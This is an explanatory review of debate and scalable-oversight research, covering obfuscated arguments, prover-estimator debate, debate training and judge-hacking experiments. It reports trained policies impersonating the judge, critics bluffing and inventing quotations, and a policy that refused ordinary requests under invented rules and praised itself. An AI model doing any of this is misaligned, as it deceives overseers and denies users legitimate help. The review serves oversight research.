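*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that when people played the game on physics questions, dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The dishonest debater starts with a false answer and, in each round, argues for a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After many rounds, some of the claims are almost certainly false, but neither debater knows which ones.

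Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be composite, although nobody has published its factors. A liar who wants to show that it has no prime factors picks a number X and makes two separate claims, that it has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one claim is false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify the false claim could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest side could explain that factoring is hard. They found the physics versions much harder to distinguish from honest arguments.

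Suppose an argument has a hundred steps. One debater defends all of them, and the other says that one is wrong but can't find it. The judge sees the same thing whether the argument is false and the objector is honest, or the argument is sound and the objector is lying. Ruling for the defender allows obfuscated arguments to win, but ruling for the objector allows anyone to defeat a long, correct argument by claiming that it has a hidden flaw. If there is one flaw, checking a random step finds it only 1% of the time.

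Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when the argument is small enough for the debaters to find a flaw with the computation available, or robust enough to fail only if many of its steps fail.

### Making the prover find the error

One solution is to require a debater to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* takes this approach, but it loses the main advantage of debate, which is that most of the tree is never written out.

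*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short path through the tree but changes who has to point out an error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice must then pick one probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither of them can find the flaw in Alice's argument, Alice can't find a flaw in Bob's probabilities either, and Bob wins.

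Suppose exactly one step in the hundred-step argument is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true, which is the best estimate anyone could make given what the two of them know. These estimates are consistent with the argument failing, and Alice gains nothing on average by challenging any of them, so Bob defeats the false argument without finding the error.

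A sound argument loses when a dishonest Bob gives the same numbers. Alice knows that every step is true, but each of Bob's probabilities is off by only one percentage point, so a challenge achieves little. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not overturn the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion needs only 60 of 100 pieces of evidence to hold, and all 100 do. To flatly deny it, Bob must rate the evidence below 60% on average, so Alice can find a number that is off by at least 40 points.

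Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees, under assumptions about how the problem breaks into parts. An honest prover with a stable argument can win against any estimator. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable, with computing power comparable to the prover's. The estimator does this by repeatedly playing the prover's strategy against itself until the prover would accept the estimator's probabilities. Stability therefore affects how many true claims the protocol accepts, but not how many false ones. The protocol could still reject many true claims, because a long proof fails if any single line does, and the protocol will reject it unless the prover can find a more robust argument.

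The theory is not yet settled. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. Three new co-authors found and fixed the error in the July 2026 version. A majority vote over several pieces of evidence for each subclaim can make an argument stable if the pieces are independent, but the protocol cannot check that they are. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by someone who does not work on debate protocols, formalises this gap, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already listed as open. The gap also matters for *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a trained system is safe. The sketch assumes both a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments and the stability that this protocol needs.

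### Training debaters on branching self-play

The theory describes what happens when debaters play well, but not whether training a language model to win debates makes a judge more accurate. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with versions of Claude 2. The debaters became more convincing, but their skill had no strong relationship with the judge's accuracy.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, got a clearer result with a smaller model, Llama-3-8B. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Unlike in the 2018 game, the program assigned the sides, so one copy always had to defend a wrong answer. Each debater made two speeches, without seeing the other's speech from the same round. The judge, a version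 of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, gave its confidence in each side.

The training data came from a small conversation tree. The program sampled two speeches at each of one debater's two turns, which gave four endings per debate. It scored each speech by the judge's average confidence in that debater across the endings that followed it. This produced three pairs of speeches per debate, one from the first turn and two from the second, or 7,512 pairs from both sides of 1,252 questions. Arnesen and colleagues ran two rounds of this process.

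They also changed DPO so that it no longer treats a narrow win the same as a large one. Instead of marking one speech as the winner, they set a target for the probability that speech 1 beats speech 2:

target = σ( γ · (r₁ − r₂) )

Here r₁ and r₂ are the speeches' scores, and γ was 7 for debate. Scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give a target probability of about 67%, and scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 99.6%. The policy is trained to match these probabilities, so a comparison with close scores changes it less than one with a clear winner.

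The fully trained debater won an estimated 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this stage of training. The judge's accuracy on debates between two copies of the same debater rose by 4 percentage points, although the debaters' reward didn't depend on the right answer. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant, a model that argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. The judge went from siding with the consultant 36% of the time to 50%, but the judge's accuracy showed no upward trend.

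After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultant seemed to quote less and mostly repeated its earlier quotes. The debater's tactics also worked on a different judge, an ordinary GPT-4o. The two judges' win rates correlated at 0.98 across debaters and 0.51 across consultants, which suggests that the consultant had partly learned the quirks of the judge it trained against.

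It is less clear that refutation had much to do with the gain. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three ways of using consultants:

| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's speeches | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, though neither has seen the other's speeches | 75% |
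| Debate | Both sides together, with replies to each other | 77% |

Seven of the nine points of accuracy separating single consultancy from debate appear even when the speakers don't respond to each other. One-round debates, in which no one can respond, gave the same accuracy as two-round debates. In this task, a judge who can't read the story mostly needs good quotes from both sides. Training against an opponent seems to push debaters to supply those quotes, but supplying quotes is different from catching a lie.

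### Searching the debate tree without training

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied what each part of a debate contributes when the judge can see the whole problem. It generated a large debate tree and selected from it, which is much cheaper than a separate training run for every variation. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The critiques and rebuttals alone took 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read the debate and estimated the probability that each solution was correct, for about $3.

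Selection stands in for training. Best-of-n draws n items at random from a pool, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest score. There is no need to actually make the draws, because the chance of ending up with a particular item a has an exact formula:

P(select a) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

N is the size of the pool, and r is the rank of a, with the best solution ranked N. The first term is the chance that no draw beats a, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse than a. With 50 solutions and n = 1, each has a 2% chance of selection. With n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance, and the top five together have 65%. Increasing n imitates a policy trained more heavily for the judge's approval.

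The calculation starts at the leaves. For each solution, the program ranks the critiques from most to least damaging and applies the formula with a separate setting, m, which controls how hard the critic is trying. This gives

value of solution a = Σ P(select c) · J(a, c)

where the sum runs over the critiques c, and J(a, c) is the judge's score for the solution after reading critique c. The program then ranks the solutions by these values and applies the formula again with n. As both settings grow, the result approaches the solution whose worst critique does the least damage:

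max over a of ( min over c of J(a, c) )

With a rebuttal round, the program first favours the best rebuttals to each critique, then the most damaging critiques and finally the best solutions.

Raising m moves the estimate smoothly from the average case toward the worst case. For the earlier replies, raising m from 1 to 2 lowers A's value from 0.6 to 0.45, below B's 0.5. Because m is separate from the number of critiques in the pool, sampling more critiques makes the estimate more precise without making it more pessimistic.

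The main experiment covered 28 questions from three sources: LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step). All have known answers. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on ARC. On LiveCodeBench, the judge's confidence rose but the chosen solutions became less accurate. This is judge hacking, where selection or training exploits the judge's errors instead of finding better answers. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on LiveCodeBench and Lean. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC but lowered it on Lean, where the judge became more likely to accept wrong proofs.

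Longer debates also use more text, so Arcadia Alignment tested giving the proposer extra room to think instead. Debate was still better on LiveCodeBench and ARC, but the extra thinking was better on Lean. If the same held during training, a developer with Lean problems would do better to use the compute for longer solutions, and could get the reward from the proof checker anyway.

Optimizing the critiques or the rebuttals had no measurable effect on accuracy overall. An ordinary prompted critic did about as well as one selected to win, which may count against self-play, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Stronger selection also makes the estimates noisier because they depend on fewer samples. The unoptimized critic (m = 1) had the advantage that each solution's value was averaged over 50 critiques, which removed a lot of noise from the judge's scores. A follow-up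 analysis found that this averaging had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging critiques added little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. A training run that generates only one critique per answer wouldn't get the benefit of averaging.

The overall figure also hides differences between problems. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, stronger critics helped because they found a numerical counterexample. On another, even the stronger critic couldn't find one, and optimizing the critic made the results worse.

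In one published example, the proposed program uses an incorrect formula, N·M·(N·M + N − 1), for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star with N arms of length M. A weak critique gives the true answer for two arms of length one as 6 and concludes that the formula matches by accident. The judge still gives the program a 59% chance of being correct. A strong critique gives the answer for the same case as 4, and the judge's estimate drops to zero. The true answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach one end and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge therefore reached the right verdict after reading a critique with the wrong number, but it had to answer in a single word without working anything out.

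### When a critic informs the judge

Arcadia Alignment measured whether debate selects better answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured whether it helps a judge label a given answer correctly, which is what a training reward needs. Their critic reads the proposer's answer and can agree or disagree. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer defends its answer with no critic.

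The judges were scored with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Their reasoning was also reviewed to see how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had done its own check instead of summarizing what the others had said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
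|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, which makes 7.3 the safer figure.

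Elasky and colleagues trace the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's objections as claims to check. It isn't enough for a model to check answers better than it produces them, because that was true in all five pairings. In the two that failed, the critic was about as good a classifier as the judge, so the judge had little to learn from it. The judges also did less checking once a critic had spoken.

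This diagnosis is promising but tentative, because it rests on only five pairings. Both conditions held in the same three cases and failed in the same two, so the data can't separate their effects or rule out that stronger models are just better at debating and judging. The diagnosis is still a useful test to run before training. A developer can measure separately how well the critic and the judge classify questions with known answers, then read a sample of verdicts to see whether the judge checks anything.

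In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's rate of approving wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed its rate of rejecting right ones. This matters for training because approving a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it, while rejecting a right one mostly wastes an example.

In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, verdicts with and without rebuttals matched in 94 to 99% of cases. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's results on code and puzzles, but the critics had different instructions. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, so every correct solution was attacked and needed a defence. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree, which left fewer false accusations to answer. This could explain the different results, though nobody has tested it directly. If the explanation is right, rebuttals become more valuable as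 training pushes the critic to win, since a zero-sum reward gives it an incentive to attack correct answers.

### Letting the debaters change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, question whether the two sides should compete. Their protocol starts with two different models that disagree about a question. At each turn, both look for the crux, the premise or step they disagree on, and each decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns. The judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

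On 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, weak judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with this protocol, 57.0% when they only read independent arguments from the two models, and 49.2% with standard debate. The protocol beat standard debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets.

Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at the start, so picking between the two answers at random would give 50% accuracy. Debate did no better than that. Always trusting the stronger model of each pair would give 64.6%, slightly more than the new protocol achieved, although a real overseer might not know which model is stronger. The new protocol's accuracy also differed a lot between pairs. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, it was 67.6%, compared with 64.9% for trusting Kimi alone. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 56.5%, compared with 64.4%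 for trusting Claude alone.

The judge also has very little to do. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. When both settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never corrected it. The protocol is therefore closer to consultation between two experts than to supervision. It also assumes that both models are trying to find the truth, whereas debate makes them compete because one of them might not be. Training on the outcome would reward agreement itself, and copies of one model can reach a majority or a consensus on a mistake they all share.

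Debate did better than cooperation when the judge was more capable. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, cooperation was 6.3 points ahead of debate for the weakest judges but 3.7 and 2.8 points behind for the two stronger groups. Hearing two experts attack each other's arguments helps a judge that can follow them, but a judge that can't does better when the experts work out the answer together.

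## What happens when models are trained by reinforcement on debates

Picking the best of fifty answers puts only mild pressure on a judge. Reinforcement learning puts much more pressure on it, because the policy changes after every batch and can drift toward answers the original model would almost never write. If one of those answers fools the judge, training makes it more common. Arnesen and colleagues stopped after two rounds of DPO, so their experiment on short stories couldn't show how a long run affects a judge.

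Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a longer experiment at Google DeepMind in which they trained a model on mathematics problems. In some runs a judge alone scored the answers, and in others a critic argued against each answer before the judge decided. With the judge alone, the model learned to fool the judge and then got worse at mathematics. With the critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed near its peak.

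### One model in two roles

The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model with frozen weights. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues chose a weaker judge because they think developers may use each generation of models to judge the training of the next. They had reference answers to all the problems, but in the judge-based runs they used those answers only to measure results.

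A single set of weights plays both roles. As the proposer, the model thinks in private and then writes a solution. As the critic, it reads the solution, thinks in private again and writes a short critique. The judge reads everything except the private thinking and decides whether the final answer is correct. The program draws eight verdicts and sets the rewards:

proposer's reward r = votes for the proposer / 8

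critic's reward = 1 − r

If the proposer wins six of the eight votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Repeated voting doesn't help against a style of answer that reliably fools the judge, because answers in that style will win all eight votes.

Kenton and colleagues build a very small tree for each problem with a method they call prefix-then-diverge. The program picks one turn at random and generates the turns before it once. It then samples several replies at that turn and continues each to the end of the debate, with a single sample per later turn. They train the policy only on the replies at the branching point.

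Suppose a debate has three turns and the program samples four replies wherever it branches. A full tree would have 64 endings, while prefix-then-diverge produces four and still trains equally on every turn. But each reply has only one continuation, as in the counselling study, so a good solution can lose to a critique that succeeds by chance.

### Measuring judge hacking

A rising reward can mean that the answers are improving or that the judge is making more mistakes in the policy's favour. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues compare the judge's verdicts with the reference answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). The MCC combines the numbers of correct answers accepted (TP), wrong answers rejected (TN), wrong answers accepted (FP) and correct answers rejected (FN).

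MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. For example, suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 60 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.52. Later it accepts 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones. It now accepts 96% of answers, up from 70%, although the answers are no better, and its MCC has dropped to 0.20. Its accuracy has fallen only from 80% to 72%, which makes the problem look much smaller.

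Kenton and colleagues count any fall in MCC during training as reward hacking, which is a little broad. As a policy improves, its obvious mistakes disappear and the remaining ones are harder to spot, so MCC could fall without any exploitation. A fall in both MCC and accuracy is much stronger evidence of reward hacking, and both fell in the runs without a critic.

### Debate compared with the judge alone

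| Source of the reward | Peak validation accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.7263 | 3 |
| Debate | 0.7474 | 4 |
| Reference answers (RLVR) | 0.7730 | 1 |

RLVR serves as an approximate ceiling, since no judge should give a better signal than the answers themselves. Debate closed a bit less than half of the gap between the judge alone and that ceiling:

share of the gap recovered = (0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

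In absolute terms this is only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but note that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% is also rough. Given the uncertainty they report for the three peaks, the true share could be from about 15% to 75%.

Comparing peak accuracy favours the judge-only runs, because their accuracy declined after the peak, while accuracy under debate levelled off. A developer needs reference answers to know when to stop, and without them would probably train past the peak and end up with a worse model. The levelling off is therefore more useful in practice than the extra two points.

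To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning could delay hacking by itself, which makes the two set-ups harder to compare. A judge-only run at the same pace would be a useful check.

The proposers' behaviour suggests that the critic mattered. Without one, the proposer learned to sound authoritative and to write passages that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained impersonation, and by 60% almost all of them did. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Proposers trained with a critic didn't develop these habits, although they still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

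In one judge-only example, letters arrive on a secretary's desk in order from 1 to 9, each placed on top of the pile, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first, which gives 2^7 = 128 orders. But letter 9 could arrive at any point in the afternoon, or the secretary could already have typed it, so the right answer is 704. The judge accepted the proposer's solution, although much of it was imagined approval.

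In one example from the debate runs, a solution calculated a minimum from a boundary value that no positive numbers can reach. The critic pointed this out within its 100-word limit, and the judge checked the algebra and ruled against the proposer. In another example, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge rejected it. These cases are hand-picked, but they show the kind of exchange debate is meant to produce.

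Kenton and colleagues also tested whether self-play was cycling instead of making progress, as Irving and colleagues had feared, by having proposers and critics from different points in training play each other. Proposers kept improving against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, while critics stopped improving at around 25%. There was no clear cycling, but the paired versions were only 5% of the run apart, so the test could have missed a slower cycle.

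They also found that fooling a judge generalises more easily than mathematics does. When they trained on a fifth of the data, the RLVR policy fell much further behind on validation problems, while the judge-only policy's reward on those problems declined much less. Mathematical skills are often specific to a type of problem, but exploiting a weakness in the judge may work on all types. A few exploitable problems in the training set could therefore affect the policy's behaviour on all problems.

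### Weaker judges and misleading players

Kenton and colleagues next weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to under fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Hacking began sooner. The judge's MCC held up best when the proposer could rebut the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no debate, and accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did with a critique alone. Adding a rebuttal made no difference for the normal judge.

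This may partly explain why rebuttals helped in some of Arcadia Alignment's tests but not in those of Elasky and colleagues. An extra round seems to help mainly when the judge would otherwise fail.

In the transcripts with the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed and even invented quotations from the solution, and the proposer's rebuttals were full of accusations and emphatic formatting. These later turns were often dishonest, but the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read, so accuracy still improved.

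In another test, the prompt told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Accuracy started much lower than with the normal prompt but rose to about the same peak. The simplest explanation is that the proposer was rewarded for winning the judge's approval, and solving the problem was an easier way to get it than defending a wrong answer. The judge-only proposer also recovered, so the recovery came mostly from reinforcement learning, not debate. Debate's advantage was again that the judge stayed reliable for longer.

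Kenton and colleagues rightly call this a mild test. A deceptive habit from earlier training may be much harder to remove than an instruction in the prompt. They also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, but training didn't correct that behaviour. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts got worse, yet the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as usual.

### Remedies that failed

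Debate is complicated to run, so Kenton and colleagues also tried simpler remedies. In one, they showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, hoping that a correct solution would expose the flaws in a wrong one. The policy hacked this judge faster than the ordinary judge, because it learned efficiently from the comparisons what the judge preferred, and those preferences depended on more than correctness.

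This is a warning for conversation trees in general, because a preference pair labelled by a model is the same kind of comparison. Comparing sibling replies removes differences in conversation history, but the winner may still be the reply that best exploits the judge.

Asking the proposer for short numbered steps lowered the peak, and the hacking eventually became worse. In preliminary runs, critics that stayed fixed while the proposer trained did no better than no critic. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that a fixed critic does about as well as one selected to win. A possible explanation is that reinforcement learning, unlike selection, can find new exploits that a fixed critic never learns to answer.

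### What the critic learns

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the reference answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have been too unlikely to change its verdict. Debate can only use what the critic conveys to the judge, which may be one reason it didn't reach RLVR's accuracy.

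The task adds to the difficulty because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a flawed argument can still reach the right answer. So even after the critic finds a faulty step, the judge may need to solve the problem from scratch, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer, the judge favoured the longer text, and the critic won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, reports that accuracy then collapsed. This makes sense, because if every solution loses, right or wrong, sibling solutions all get the same score and the proposer has nothing to learn from.

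Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, fixed the problem. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will end in judge hacking unless something restrains the players. But a limit can stop the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Developers also have to find a suitable limit by trial and error, and without reference answers they would have trouble noticing a bad choice.

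The critic's instructions had much less effect than the limit. A critic prompted to confirm correct solutions often did so early in training. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't regard this as a failure in itself. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt, since users would see only the proposer's first answer. In their view, the critic may lie as long as the first answers become more accurate. But they object to its cruder tactics and want to reduce them in future work.

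The lawyer comparison is less reassuring when both players share the same weights. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope that debate will stop minor cheating in training from growing into a general tendency to misbehave. But rewarding a model for bluffing as the critic could encourage the same tendency, and accuracy on mathematics problems wouldn't reveal it. Separate weights for the two roles would reduce this risk but double the memory needed.

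All of these results come from mathematics, where even a clever bluff can be checked against a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling persuasion from sound reasoning on subjective questions, which are also where developers most need a judge.

### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment around the same time. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder problems from MATH, with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. Debate improved the proposer's accuracy to a level between the results for the judge alone and for RLVR. But the judge's verdicts became much less reliable, especially when the critic had a second turn, because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

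The critic had learned to condemn every solution strongly. Accuracy could still rise because training compares several answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but they still get a higher average reward than wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how capable each model was before training. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and recognise correct solutions, which they think is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. The Gemini policy had a lot to learn in both roles.

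The rules of the debate probably matter as much. In the longer debates, Wells and colleagues gave the critic the last word, while Kenton and colleagues gave it to the proposer. Wells and colleagues also let the critic write several hundred words. When Kenton and colleagues removed their word limit, their critic also came to dominate the debate, so the two experiments disagree less than their main results suggest. Wells and colleagues report only one random seed, so the exact differences between their protocols are uncertain.

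### Prover-estimator debate in practice

Both experiments used a simple exchange of solution and critique rather than the prover-estimator protocol, which theorists designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with the prover-estimator protocol, but the models learned almost nothing.

Theory gives little guidance about whether training should work. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that if both debaters already know the rule for verifying arguments, a proposer that plays to win will always propose the true answer. But debaters in training have to work out the rule from the verdicts they receive, and a proof about perfect play doesn't show whether they can.

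Guan and Hou used reading questions from QuALITY and gave the prover and the estimator separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. At the end of each debate, a larger model checked the last subclaim several times and took a majority vote. The estimator trained in every iteration to reduce its Brier score:

Brier score = (y − p)²

Here p is the estimator's probability, and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The prover trained with GRPO in every fifth iteration and earned rewards for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

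The estimator's score fluctuated without steady improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's policy hardly changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. In a sample transcript, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that the problem is structural: gradient-based training can be unable to reach a strategy that is optimal in theory. They could be right, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. In 100 iterations, the small prover had only about 20 rounds of updates. A model that can't split a claim into relevant parts isn't really playing the game the theory describes, and the debates were too shallow for obfuscated arguments to arise. Their suggested next steps, such as training the estimator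 on its own first, would help show whether the obstacle is the protocol or the models.

### Would a better judge be enough?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton doubt that a better judge would be enough to prevent exploitable mistakes, because they suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested better judges, without debate, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026).

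gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, served as the standard of quality. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The small judges then provided the rewards for training policies on open-ended requests, and gpt-oss-120b graded the policies on 1,000 new requests.

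When judges scored immediately, most policies eventually got top marks from their own judge while their scores from the large model fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed this hacking but didn't prevent it. When judges reasoned before scoring, the policies' scores from the large model kept rising, and rose sharply after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

The best-scoring policy had stopped doing what users asked. In all 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected, it refused an ordinary request, justified the refusal with an invented rule, and then praised its own response. Extra warnings in the large model's instructions didn't help. On a creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, so the strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training.

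The judges' performance on a fixed test didn't predict any of this. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement with the large model.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the large model | Large model's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, immediate score with a marking guide | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Fell |
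| 4B, reasoning copied from the large model | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the large model | 89.3 | Rose |

The 14B judge with a marking guide agreed with the large model more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, but only training against the 4B judge produced policies that the large model rated highly. Judges that copied the large model's reasoning may also have copied its errors, so that an exploit that worked on the small judge also worked on the large one. If so, these judges weren't harder to fool, and training against them led to exploits that fool more judges.

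This is a problem for extending debate to tasks without checkable answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful held-out model as a stand-in for the truth on such tasks. Liu and colleagues had such a model, and its scores were highest for a policy that refused to do the work, so people would also have to read a sample of the outputs.

Developers can also change how the policy learns instead of changing the judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge was given the correct answers to school mathematics problems and scored the policy's answers. The policy still learned to get high scores with meaningless formatting. Large gradients tended to appear as this hacking began, and penalizing them prevented it. A weaker judge with the penalty did as well as a stronger one without it. The penalty helps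 only if exploits come with large gradients, and otherwise it could make hacking worse.

A capable judge may still be bad at using a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known technologies, without any training. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The two judges were about equally accurate beforehand, so their starting accuracy did not indicate which one would benefit.

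Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the same experiment. That is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, although about half of the judges had started with a mistaken view of the topic. People are also far too slow to supply enough verdicts for reinforcement learning. Panels of models are faster, but none of the panels Carro and colleagues tested was significantly more accurate after a debate. Voudouris argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that juries of people help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify errors the jurors share.

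## Critique and revision under written principles

Debate works best when a question has a right answer. If someone asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's wifi, there is no reference answer to check against, and developers want a reply that is safe but still useful. They can write down principles for a good reply and have the model apply them to its own drafts. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced this method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI* and called the list of principles a constitution.

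### From a draft to a revision

The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which usually complies with harmful requests. The program gives the model a prompt designed to provoke a bad reply, and the model writes a draft. The program then picks one of 16 principles at random. Each principle has two instructions, one to point out a certain kind of harm in the draft and one to rewrite the draft without it. The model writes the critique and then the revision. The revision replaces the draft, the program draws another principle, and the cycle runs four times in all.

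In one published example, the prompt asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the draft gives practical tips.

| Round | Critique | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The draft helps with a crime, and stealing cheap items can hurt poorer communities | Advises against theft and suggests food banks |
| 2 | The reply is perfect | Almost unchanged |
| 3 | The reply should mention that theft is illegal and discourage it more strongly | Adds a plea not to commit a crime |
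| 4 | Talk of illegality may be too intense for young children | Calls stealing wrong and leaves out the law |

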